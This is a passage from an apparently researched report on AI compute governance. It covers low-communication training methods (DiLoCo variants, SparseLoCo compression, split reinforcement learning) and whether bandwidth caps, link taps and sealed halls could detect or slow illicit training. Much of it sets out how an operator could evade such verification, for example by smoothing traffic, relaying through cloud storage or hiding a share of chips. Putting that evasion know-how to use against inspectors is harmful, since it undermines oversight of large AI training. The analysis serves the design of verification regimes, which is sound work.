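A verifier watching INTELLECT-1's lines would have seen them fill up for several minutes about every 45 minutes. Plain DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but leaves these peaks, and the chips stand idle during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a smoother version. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main changes in Streaming DiLoCo.

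The first technique is to divide the model into fragments and exchange them at different times. With 24 fragments and an interval of 24 steps, a site sends a different fragment at each step, so it still sends each one only once per interval. This sharply lowers the peak bandwidth without changing the total amount of data sent.

The other change lets each site keep training while a fragment is in transit. The site receives the averaged fragment a few steps late and merges it into weights that have since changed. Quality hardly changes if the delay is short. Sending and computing now happen at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the speed of the run.

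Both changes make link measures less effective. A tap set up to detect regular bursts would record a fairly steady stream instead, and an operator could use a capped line at its limit around the clock. Kryś and colleagues add that an operator can vary the interval by several steps to obscure any remaining pattern.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), by another team at Google, examines how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Rahman used its results to calibrate his simulator, and concludes from them that larger models lose less from long intervals between synchronizations and from averaging many replicas. If that holds at much larger sizes, DiLoCo would work best on the models that an agreement is most likely to restrict.

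### Covenant-72B and error feedback

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run, in which volunteers trained a model of 72.7 billion weights over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 sites contributed to each round, with an average of 17, and each site had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The sites trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging data, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

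The exchange was this short because of a compression method called SparseLoCo. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block, rounded to 2 bits. The site also has to send the position of each number in its block, which takes 12 bits. It therefore spends 14 bits on one number in 64, whereas an uncompressed update spends 32 bits on every number:

64 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 146

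The update shrinks from 291 gigabytes to about 2. Measured against 16-bit numbers, the compression factor is 73.

Each site leaves out more than 98 per cent of the numbers in every round. Error feedback keeps most of that information from being lost. The site stores whatever it did not send, and adds it to the next update after shrinking it by 5 per cent:

sent = compress(0.95 × leftover + update)

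new leftover = 0.95 × leftover + update − sent

If later rounds push in the same direction, a change that was too small to send builds up in the leftover until it is among the 64 largest in its block and is sent. The leftover takes up memory at the site but is never itself sent over the link.

Outgoing traffic was very low, at two gigabytes every 21 minutes, or an average of 1.6 MB/s. Incoming traffic was much higher, because each site downloaded the updates of all the others and averaged them itself. With 20 sites, that was 38 gigabytes per round, or about 30 MB/s. A central server could average the updates and return one result, but each site chooses its own numbers to send, so the average could contain up to 20 times as many entries as a single update. The server would have to compress it again to keep incoming traffic low, which Covenant-72B did not try.

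The reported line speeds don't fit these amounts of data. Lidin and colleagues assume limits of 110 Mb/s out and 500 Mb/s in for each node. At those speeds, sending 2 gigabytes would take 145 seconds and receiving 38 gigabytes about ten minutes, both well over the 70 seconds they measured. The times would roughly match if the limits applied to each of a site's eight chips, but that is a guess. The run is good evidence of how little data a site has to send, but weaker evidence that a 110 Mb/s line can carry it without longer pauses.

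Each site uploaded its updates to a commercial cloud storage service and downloaded the others' updates from there, so the sites never connected to each other directly. A tap that recorded only addresses would have shown a computer exchanging data with a well-known storage provider. Because volunteers could be dishonest, the organisers had to test updates before accepting them. An operator who controlled every site could skip this step.

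Covenant-72B's quality is about that of ordinary models from 2023. Lidin and colleagues compared it with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and with K2, an openly documented model of 65 billion weights:

| Test (per cent correct) | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
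| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

They point out that this is not a controlled comparison. The three models learned from different text, and Covenant-72B finished on better material, which improved its results on the harder tests. The scores rule out a severe loss of quality from the slow links, but a loss equivalent to 10 or 20 per cent of the computing could easily go unnoticed. The team also had to adjust the run by hand. Late in training, progress stalled until they reduced the outer optimiser's step size by about a third.

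Compression on its own has a weaker record. The same comparison includes Psyche Consilience, a model of 40 billion weights trained in another run over the internet, in which sites exchanged compressed updates at every step. It scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four answers, and did worse than a conventional model of 7 billion weights on every test. Again, something other than compression could have caused the poor results.

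### Sites that arrive late or drop out

In plain DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one at each exchange. INTELLECT-1 could handle machines joining and leaving one at a time, but when four of its 12 machines failed together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. An evader with sites in several countries, or with a line that inspectors sometimes disconnect, would want a training method that better tolerates slow or disconnected sites.

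Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version from Google, removes the wait. Each site trains at its own speed and exchanges fragments with a central synchroniser. The synchroniser needs fragments from only a minimum number of sites, which can be one. If the line is fast enough to leave spare time, the synchroniser waits a little longer for the others. It then averages the fragments it has received, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that was offline picks up the current model weights when it returns.

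The short extra wait turned out to be important. In one experiment, the team trained a model of 2 billion weights on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds:

| Rule for the synchroniser | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed with any one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed with any one, after a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

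The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips, so Google has now built the kind of hub that Scher and Thiergart assumed. Such a hub draws far less power than a site full of AI chips and would be harder to find.

Sites can also take part only some of the time. The team ran four groups of chips continuously and added up to 12 more at intervals, as if spare capacity became available each night. The run finished in 62 per cent of the original time with no clear loss of quality. An operator could use declared halls in the same way when user demand is low.

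*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also contains the best comparisons with ordinary training, because the team trained the same models on the same data both ways. With eight groups of chips, the two methods performed about equally for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. In the longest test, a model of 5 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens scored an average of 70.1 on text and 58.7 on images with ordinary training, and 69.8 and 58.8 with Decoupled DiLoCo. Simulated breakdowns on the scale of a cluster of 1.2 million chips barely changed the scores, although the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

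Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it also used the method to train a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. That is a modest speed for a data centre, but at least 2,000 times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart propose for a pod.

### Which savings multiply

Sending updates less often and compressing them give savings that multiply, because one reduces the number of updates and the other reduces the size of each. Covenant-72B sent an update every 30 steps and compressed it 73-fold, which together reduced the data sent about 2,200-fold compared with sending ordinary 16-bit gradients at every step.

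An evader may not be able to combine the longest interval from one experiment with the strongest compression from another. Using DiLoCo's 500 steps with Covenant-72B's compression would cut the data sent by a factor of about 36,000, but none of these runs came close to that. Lidin and colleagues chose an interval of 30 steps and state that INTELLECT-1's interval of 100 reduces quality. The longer the sites train apart, the more their updates differ, and heavy compression might then discard more of the useful information.

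The savings from different kinds of compression also overlap. SparseLoCo uses 14 bits for each number it sends, 12 for its position and 2 for its value, so rounding the value to 1 bit would save only another 7 per cent. A better code could in theory cut the positions to about 7.4 bits and make the update a third smaller, but Lidin and colleagues found that codes approaching this limit took too long to compute.

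Sending fragments at different times and training during the exchange don't reduce the total data sent. Training during the exchange can at most double the speed of a run, and only when computing and sending take equally long. Tolerating late sites reduces waiting time but not the amount of data. Only longer intervals between exchanges and stronger compression therefore help a run stay under a limit on total volume. For a limit on the momentary rate, smoother traffic helps too.

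Published figures sometimes combine these effects. The news site NeuronFeed, in *google deepmind unveils decoupled diloco for distributed ai training*, reports that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gb/s across eight data centres where ordinary training needs 198 Gb/s, a ratio of about 236. Exchanging each fragment once every 24 steps cuts the total data sent by a factor of only 24. The rest of the reduction must come from compression or from allowing more time for each transfer. Extra time lowers the data rate but not the total sent, so it would not help a training run stay within a volume limit.

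### What the runs mean for the caps

Covenant-72B's saving of 2,200 times is the largest that any of these runs achieved on a model of useful size. It is about a fifth of what Scher and Thiergart assumed. It is also about 20 times Epoch AI's figure of 100, so a verifier who relied on that figure would set the cap too high. Clymer's estimates imply a saving of 100,000 times, far more than any of these experiments achieved.

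With Covenant-72B's settings, a replica of Llama would send 11.1 gigabytes every 30 steps. Under the proposed cap of 1 Mb/s, a pod of 128 chips would need about 25 hours to send the results of three minutes of computing, making the run about 480 times slower than normal. Scher and Thiergart aimed for a 100-fold slowdown, so the cap has a comfortable margin against the methods that researchers have demonstrated so far.

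A cap at the building's edge is much less effective. A hall of 100,000 chips could complete 30 steps in about 30 seconds, and sending the update at its allowed 66 MB/s would take 168 seconds, so the run would be five or six times slower. The operator could avoid even that slowdown by having the hall train for about 165 steps between updates. INTELLECT-1 used 100 steps with 10 billion weights, and Douillard and colleagues used 500 with far smaller models, so 165 would be a modest extension of either.

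### How far the evidence reaches

| Run | Weights | Sites | Line speed | Steps between exchanges | Data saving | Same model trained normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 150 million | 8 | not varied | 500 | 500 times | slightly worse than DiLoCo |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 10 billion | up to 14 | 0.5–4 Gb/s | 100 | 200 times | no |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72.7 billion | up to 20 | 110 Mb/s out, 500 Mb/s in (assumed) | 30 | 2,200 times | no |
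| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | 2–9 billion | 8 | 2–5 Gb/s in the separate 12-billion run | 24 | at least 24 times | about equal |

In May 2026, Rahman described Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as many, and GPT-5 (2025) took nearly 140 times as many, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Rahman cites. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-weight model that contributors around the world trained together using reinforcement learning, which makes different demands on the links.

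There is some evidence that DiLoCo's quality penalty shrinks as models grow, but it is limited. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the method improves relative to ordinary training at larger scales, in line with the scaling study of 2025. Both papers come from Google, where DiLoCo originated, and the direct comparisons stop at 9 billion weights. Individual test scores also vary too much for a few of them to reveal a penalty of a few per cent. After further training to answer questions, the 5-billion-weight model from Decoupled DiLoCo was almost 3 points behind the ordinarily trained one on a test of knowledge and almost 12 points ahead in mathematics.

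At least one experiment had a less favorable result. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) applied the method to nanochat, an open project for training a small chatbot for about $100. According to the Google team, the DiLoCo version came out worse than ordinary training, and further training did not close the gap. A penalty that shrinks with model size would be most visible in a small model, so nanochat's size may explain the result, though poorly chosen settings could also explain it.

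All of these runs lacked several conditions that matter for a sealed hall. None used a link anywhere near as slow as 1 Mb/s, and none had sites train alone for days. The sites were also small. Each of Covenant-72B's had eight chips or a few more, while a declared hall might have 100,000. Two or three large halls would have fewer updates to average than Covenant-72B's 20 sites, which should help quality. But each hall would process far more text per step, and nobody has published a test of DiLoCo with batches that large. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-R1, use only part of their weights for each token, and the largest ones in the direct comparisons used 3.8 billion.

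Public experiments probably understate what a well-funded operator could do. Volunteers and start-ups ran the largest ones, using a few hundred chips at most. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, without disclosing the distances between the sites. Companies with fast private fibre have had little reason to find out how slow a link they could train over, but a cap on link speed would give them a reason.

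## Simulations of large training runs split across sites

Experiments have not reached the size of run that an agreement would restrict, so estimates at that scale come from simulation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, modelled training inside clusters of chips under ideal conditions. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues called for such tools to include low-communication training. In May 2026, Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a simulator that includes it.

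Rahman asks whether a developer could train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B using only sites too small to need registration. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips and a consumer internet line of 100 Mb/s, and the run must finish within 740 days. A longer run would do worse than a shorter one started later with better chips and software. At today's rates of progress, the longest worthwhile run lasts about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow progress enough to extend this to two years.

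### How the simulator discounts the computing

Chips scattered over many sites achieve less than the same chips in one building. The simulator counts the operations that the chips perform and multiplies them by four efficiencies, each between 0 and 1:

useful operations = operations performed × interval × compression × replica × pipeline

The interval efficiency covers the loss from exchanging updates rarely. If H is the number of steps between exchanges, it is:

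interval efficiency = 1 − α × log₁₀(H)

For a model of 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, and it shrinks as models grow. Exchanging updates every 50 steps therefore loses about 9 per cent of the computing, and exchanging them every 500 steps loses about 14 per cent. Based on the published results of Covenant-72B, Rahman assumes that sites can compress their updates 150-fold and lose only 1 per cent.

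Replica efficiency ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and accounts for most of the efficiency loss in most of the simulated runs. Replicas that learn from different text can arrive at different solutions, and the average of two good solutions may be worse than either. Pipeline efficiency applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and have to compress the intermediate results that pass between them.

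A further adjustment accounts for the model's size. Small sites have little memory and can only hold small models, so a developer with a lot of computing power has to train a small model on far more text than suits its size. A larger model would reach the same quality with fewer operations. In the simulator, a run as large as Llama's needs 625 sites and $441 million of hardware. The efficiencies reduce the operations that count to 15 per cent of the total, and the adjustment for size reduces them to about 5 per cent. Rahman thinks this adjustment is too harsh in mild cases, because developers often choose a smaller model to make it cheaper to run.

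### What a slower line costs

Rahman also fixed the target at 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and varied the speed of the line. For each speed, the simulator looked for the cheapest arrangement of sites below the registration limit:

| Line speed | Sites | Weights | Steps between exchanges | Efficiency | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | 91 billion | 2 | 82% | $12.9 million |
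| 300 Mb/s | 23 | 91 billion | 7 | 54% | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | 160 billion | 19 | 37% | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | 250 billion | 61 | 15% | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | 310 billion | 4 | 42% | $2.79 billion |

Cutting bandwidth tenfold, from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s, multiplies the cost by 2.4, but cutting it only threefold, from 30 to 10 Mb/s, multiplies the cost by more than 23.

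Over most of the range, the cost rises because the sites have to go longer between exchanges. *(Streaming) DiLoCo Simulator*, a separate online tool, approximates the time for an exchange as twice the size of the update divided by the speed of the link. On a slower link, each site must train alone for longer or leave its chips idle. In Rahman's results, two sites that exchange every 18 steps are about as efficient as 16 sites that exchange every 2 steps, so efficiency falls with both the number of sites and the time between exchanges. The developer then needs more sites to make up for the lower efficiency, and the extra sites reduce it further.

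At 10 Mb/s, the cheapest arrangement divides each copy of the model between two sites instead of giving each site a full copy. Intermediate results for every token then have to cross the slow line, which limits how much text the chips can process. The 42 per cent efficiency figure doesn't reflect this limit because it discounts only the work the chips do, not the time they spend idle. Dividing the total operations by the number of sites shows that each site does about a hundredth as much work as an identical site on a 100 Mb/s line. If both runs take the full two years, the chips at 10 Mb/s are idle 99 per cent of the time. Each pair of sites processes only about 130 tokens per second, so the developer compensates by buying about 49,000 chips instead of 544.

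The last row is probably the least reliable. If sites kept full copies at 10 Mb/s, the model in the 100 Mb/s row would need about 190 steps between exchanges. Douillard and colleagues used 500, though on tiny models. Rahman writes that DiLoCo stays workable on slower lines if the sites compress more and exchange less often, so a developer might spend much less than $2.79 billion. The runs also produce models of different quality. After the adjustment for size, the run at 10 Mb/s is worth 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and the run at 1 Gb/s only 5.7 × 10²⁴. For the same quality, training over the slowest line costs about 130 times as much as over the fastest, although the hardware bills differ by a factor of 216.

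All the costs are for hardware alone. They leave out electricity, premises and the staff to look after thousands of sites.

### How far the simulator extrapolates

Rahman fitted the main efficiencies to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Much of the fit relies on Google's 2025 scaling study. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the Google team checked its predictions by training models of 4 and 10 billion weights, but its results for models of 405 and 671 billion weights came from simulation. Google's simulated results therefore can't serve as an independent check on Rahman's extrapolation.

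The pipeline efficiency is especially uncertain. It falls to 0.56 when a copy of the model is divided among eight sites and the assumptions about compression are cautious. For a run with 2,000 sites, that cuts the quality-adjusted computing to about half of Rahman's best guess.

Covenant-72B came out after Rahman had built the first version of the simulator, so he could use the run to test it. The run's chips were busy almost all the time, as the simulator predicted, but it compressed updates far more than the 16-fold he had assumed. He then raised the assumption to 150-fold, so the run no longer tests this part of the simulator. He also takes the model's scores as support for the simulator's predictions of quality, but the scores come from an uncontrolled comparison.

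Some of Rahman's assumptions favour the evader. He assumes enough good text for the largest runs, which would need tens of trillions of tokens without repeats, more than developers have so far gathered from the open web. He also assumes that every site finishes on time and that nobody discovers the operation for two years. He finds that even six-month runs would exceed the legal thresholds by a wide margin. He is confident that split runs can cross those thresholds, but much less sure of the exact figures above 10²⁶ operations.

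### Why Rahman rejects caps and monitoring

Rahman advises against bandwidth caps. He rates their effectiveness as high against private groups but low against states, and their burden on everyone else as extreme. He agrees that a slow connection would greatly hinder an evader, but argues that nobody could impose one on small hidden sites. Each site holds hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips, so a fast internet connection is a trivial extra cost. Inspectors can't audit every broadband customer, and a government that slowed all home connections enough to hinder evaders would face fierce opposition.

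Rahman rates traffic monitoring by internet providers as very ineffective against both private groups and states. Providers can't read encrypted traffic, and a run of more than 10²⁵ operations needs less than 40 Mb/s per site. The average American connection offers 310 Mb/s for downloads and 57 Mb/s for uploads. He concludes that evaders seem to have the advantage, although he wants more research on detection.

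### Applying the results to a sealed hall

Rahman did not simulate sealed halls, so his results apply to them only by inference. His objection to caps mostly doesn't apply, because the verifier controls the hall's boundary and doesn't need to find the site at the other end. An exchange can go no faster than its slowest link, so capping the hall's end is enough. The cap burdens only the hall's operator, who has accepted the agreement, and ordinary internet users notice nothing. Even if a state gave its secret sites whatever lines it wanted, it would have to get a line past the inspectors to evade the cap at a sealed hall.

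The objection to monitoring applies here in part. A verifier who measured only the volume of encrypted traffic would have the same difficulty as an internet provider, since 40 Mb/s (5 MB/s) is less than a tenth of the 66 MB/s that a hall of 100,000 chips might need to serve its users. But unlike the provider, the verifier of a sealed hall could insist on a tap at a point where the traffic is unencrypted.

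In other respects, a few large halls suit the violator better than hundreds of small sites. Most of the losses in the simulator come from having many replicas and from using models too small for the amount of text. A large hall can hold any current model, and two or three halls make only two or three replicas. In the simulator's smallest run, two sites synchronise every 18 steps and keep 80 per cent of their computing.

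Two equal halls gain by joining only if the efficiency stays above 50 per cent, because below that one hall would achieve more alone. For ten equal halls, the threshold is 10 per cent. A cap that stops two halls from gaining by joining could therefore still leave ten halls with a large gain.

Under the 66 MB/s cap, two halls of 100,000 chips could exchange a Llama-sized update about every 165 steps. By Rahman's formula, this interval would waste at most about 11 per cent of the computing, compared with 6 per cent for an interval of 18 steps. The replicas would also drift further apart than in his two-site run, so total efficiency would be below 80 per cent, but there is little reason in his results to expect it to fall below 50 per cent. If the formula holds for batches as large as a hall's, two halls training together would then achieve more than one hall alone, but less than 60 per cent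 more.

A cap on each pod looks much stronger. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of 1 Mb/s for a pod of 128 chips. That is about one eightieth of the bandwidth per chip in Rahman's 10 Mb/s case, where the chips were already idle almost all the time.

### The dispute over networking limits

Some of the doubts come from people who want strict controls. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system, including fixed sets of chips, for halting large training runs. They expect modest near-term benefits from fixed sets, because data centres could install slower cables or separate their pods without waiting for new chips. But they call the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable", since Google's researchers have trained models of comparable quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.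 They also worry that an operator could divide a run into tasks that each obey the limit. They would use networking limits only alongside measures that track total computing.

The effect of a hundredfold saving depends on where the cap is. It would shrink Scher and Thiergart's gap between training and serving users from a factor of 1.5 million to 15,000 for a single pod, and from about 2,000 to 20 at the edge of a hall of 100,000 chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify a speed, but their warning applies much more to loose caps than to tight ones.

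MIRI's draft agreement shows how a bandwidth limit can be too loose to catch training split across sites. It counts chips as one cluster if the bandwidth between machines exceeds 25 Gb/s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose that figure because it is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any connection outside a data centre. The sites in Rahman's main simulations need only 1/250 of that bandwidth. The draft also covered any chips networked to work together, but inspectors who found one small site would have struggled to prove that it belonged to a larger run. After seeing the simulator's results, MIRI kept the 25 Gb/s figure and extended registration to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the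 evader's costs, while Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that AI is an outgrowth of computing in general, and that proposals to govern it are either unworkable or need an extraordinary concentration of power. The published version, *It's just distributed computing*, concludes that governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing", including data, networks and software as well as chips. He would regulate particular applications instead.

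Rahman's assessment of consumer bandwidth partly supports Mueller's objection, since a bandwidth cap that covered every hidden site would also have to cover every household. Sealing a declared hall is a much smaller intervention. The objection applies more strongly to the measures that would have to accompany the seal, such as a register of chips and a search for undeclared ones.

Defenders of networking limits make more modest claims for them than critics suppose. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes limits on the links between chips as a way "to make it harder" to train large systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets a similar standard for protecting chips against tampering. Under this standard, cheating should cost companies and private groups more than compliance, and cheating by states should leave evidence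 that inspectors can find later.

Caps give mixed results by that standard. At 100 Mb/s, Rahman's evader pays about three times as much as for a single cluster, or roughly $20 million extra, which would hardly deter a large AI company. At 10 Mb/s, the cost could reach billions of dollars. A determined state could pay that, but it would also have to obtain tens of thousands of chips without anyone noticing. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number needed. In Rahman's simulations it increases the number, so a cap is more useful if the verifier also tracks chip sales.

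Ansari also complains that nobody has worked out which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart had already worked out such limits for a pod that serves text to users, and Rahman has since estimated how much they would burden an evader. Nobody has yet estimated the burden on honest users in scientific computing, which can need fast links between many chips.

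## Reinforcement learning and other work that fits under a cap

The calculations and experiments so far concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of existing text. Sites that share this work have to exchange updates about as large as the model, or compress them heavily. Reinforcement learning comes later and splits up differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. In the form now common for mathematics and programming, an automatic checker gives the reward. A round goes as follows:

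1. Chips that hold the current model write many attempts at each problem.
2. The checker scores the attempts, for example by running tests on a program.
3. Training chips adjust the weights so that the better attempts become more likely.
4. The training chips send the new weights to the chips that write the attempts.

The first step is the same work as serving users, with problems coming in and text going out. A sealed hall could generate and score the attempts while undeclared compute elsewhere updated the weights. No gradients would leave the hall, and the outgoing text would be no larger than answers to users. The only large transfer would be the new weights coming in.

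An operator who faces only a cap at the building's edge doesn't need this arrangement, because the hall can do all the training inside. It becomes useful when caps on each pod, or checks inside the hall, stop the hall from updating a large model itself. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their caps may not work against reinforcement learning, and they did not test whether they do.

### Published runs over the internet

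*INTELLECT-2* (2025) split the work between a central cluster, which updated a model of 32 billion weights, and volunteers' computers around the world, which wrote the attempts. In each round the volunteers returned 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems. The cluster made eight small updates from them and sent out a full copy of the model through relay servers. The copy was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to arrive, at about 590 Mb/s. In the main run, enough checked attempts for the next round were ready about 29 minutes after the copy arrived.

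The volunteers wasted hardly any time, because they generated attempts with slightly old weights while the next copy was on its way. The organisers allowed a lag of two rounds and thought four or five might work.

If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the longest length the organisers asked for, a whole round of text would come to about 90 megabytes at 17 bits per token. Each volunteer would then have received about 700 times as much data as all of them together sent back. The run is better evidence that the logistics work than that the training improved the model's ability. The model had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 76.6 to 78.8.

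Later work shrank the incoming transfer. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of the weights look unchanged after each update. The chips that write attempts use 16-bit weights, which can't register a change smaller than roughly one part in 256. Large updates make reinforcement learning unstable, so developers keep them small, and most fall below that limit. The training site keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit value. It needs to send only the weights whose 16-bit values have changed, which gives the receiving chips exactly the same model as a full copy would.

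In a live run over the public internet with models of 7 billion weights, the average transfer was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, about 130 times less. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a link of 0.2 Gb/s would keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time with new weights every 50 seconds. Sending full copies would need about 20 Gb/s. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports sending about 100 times less data without any loss, and *AuroraRL* (2026) uses the same property to train across distant sites.

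Unlike the savings in pretraining, this saving is exact, so it does not reduce quality. But it depends on small updates and 16-bit weights, and Miahi and Belilovsky did not test it on models with more than 7 billion weights.

*ECHO-2* (2026) limits the training site's own line to between 300 and 800 Mb/s. Workers pass pieces of the new model to one another, so delivery time stays almost constant as more workers join. Similarly, one copy could cross the boundary of a sealed hall and spread over the internal network, unless each pod had its own cap.

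### A worked example

At the speeds that Scher and Thiergart use, a hall of 100,000 H100 chips generating attempts with Llama 3.1 405B would produce about 6 million tokens per second, or 13 MB/s of compact text. Each pod of 128 chips would send out 17 KB/s, exactly as much as it would send to users, so an outgoing cap can't reduce this without cutting off users as well. If the hall keeps only the best 5 per cent of attempts, the outgoing text falls to less than 1 KB/s per pod.

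In the other direction, a full copy of the weights is 810 gigabytes. Sending only the weights that changed in one step takes 8.1 gigabytes, with a 100-fold reduction.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can shrink it further. The training site freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. For a table of weights with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it trains one table of 16,384 × r and another of r × 16,384, where r is called the rank. The product of the two is the change to the original table. At rank 16, they hold about half a million numbers, compared with 268 million in the original. Doing this for all of Llama's main tables takes about 620 million numbers, or 1.25 gigabytes.

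These are the times needed to bring each kind of update in under the proposed caps:

| Incoming transfer | Size | 1 Mb/s per pod (Scher and Thiergart) | 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 66 MB/s at the hall's edge | 1 Gb/s per rack (Lucid Computing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 810 GB | 75 days | 9 days | 3.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Changed weights, one step | 8.1 GB | 18 hours | 2.3 hours | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
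| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.25 GB | 2.8 hours | 21 minutes | 19 seconds | 10 seconds |

The two looser caps would hardly affect a run whose rounds take half an hour. The tightest would slow it, but not necessarily enough. Miahi and Belilovsky's test runs took 400 steps, and fewer than 2 per cent of the weights changed over any eight steps. If the training site sent the changes every eight steps, it would make 50 transfers of about 16 gigabytes each, which would take 75 days at 1 Mb/s. With LoRA, the site could send an update after every step and finish in 46 days.

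This is still roughly 75 times slower than *INTELLECT-2*, which made eight updates in about half an hour. But the chips would keep working while they waited for an update, whereas in pretraining they would stand idle. In the 36 hours between transfers, they could generate about 80 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, while *INTELLECT-2* used 4,096 attempts per round. How much an operator gains from so many attempts per update is unknown. They could be very useful on problems that the model solves once in a thousand tries, but most would be redundant on easier ones.

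An alert on total volume, such as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 2 gigabytes per hour, does little better. A run of *INTELLECT-2*'s size that sent only changed weights would need about 1.2 gigabytes per round, or 2.6 gigabytes per hour, which is only 0.6 gigabytes over the limit. *INTELLECT-2* also made much smaller updates than Miahi and Belilovsky did, so fewer of its weights would have changed.

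### Is a 5 per cent hidden site enough?

Clymer makes the best-known case against caps on these grounds in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* He imagines a developer who hides 5 per cent of its chips and declares the rest. The declared chips generate attempts, and the hidden chips turn the most informative ones into weight updates. He thinks a hidden share of that size is realistic because intelligence agencies have misjudged hidden stocks of weapons by a median of 15 per cent.

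New weights would have to reach the declared chips under a cap of 100 KB/s per rack. Clymer suggests splitting a 100-gigabyte model into 32 independent parts of about 3 gigabytes, each of which would load in about eight hours. The weights would be updated about 100 times less often than usual, but he expects training to tolerate the delay, partly because the model's attempts are getting longer and take more time to write anyway.

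The 95:5 split is harder to achieve than it looks. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a standard estimate that a chip performs 2 operations per weight to write a token and 6 to train on it. A site that trained on every token would therefore do three quarters of the work. A hidden site that did only 5 per cent could train on just one token in 57. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining, because writing text uses them less efficiently. If writing is half as efficient as training, the hidden site could train on about one token in 28.

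Both figures are stricter than the evidence Clymer cites, which suggests that results begin to suffer once training uses fewer than one attempt in 16. *INTELLECT-2* spent about 4.5 times as much computing on writing attempts as on updates. At that ratio, a hall of 100,000 chips would need a hidden site of about 22,000 similar chips, compared with about 5,300 under Clymer's split. Inspectors would be much more likely to find the larger site.

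Clymer spent about a week on the question and considered his conclusions tentative. He wrote that existing prototypes would probably not slow training much, though stricter measures might gain at least a year. He left open whether anyone could install those measures quickly. In a later edit he was more hopeful, and expected that some of the stricter measures would work and that prototypes would follow within months.

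One reader objected that re-running a developer's outputs would mean giving its weights to an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside and pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a large part that is useless without it. Another reader suggested watching internal documents, banning new releases and checking that registered weights fill the chips' memory, which would leave too little room for gradients. Clymer accepted these ideas as valid but was looking for measures that need no trust in existing hardware. To stop reinforcement learning, the memory check would also have to leave no room for a second model, or even for a LoRA update of about a gigabyte, because chips that only generate attempts never store gradients.

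### How much training works this way

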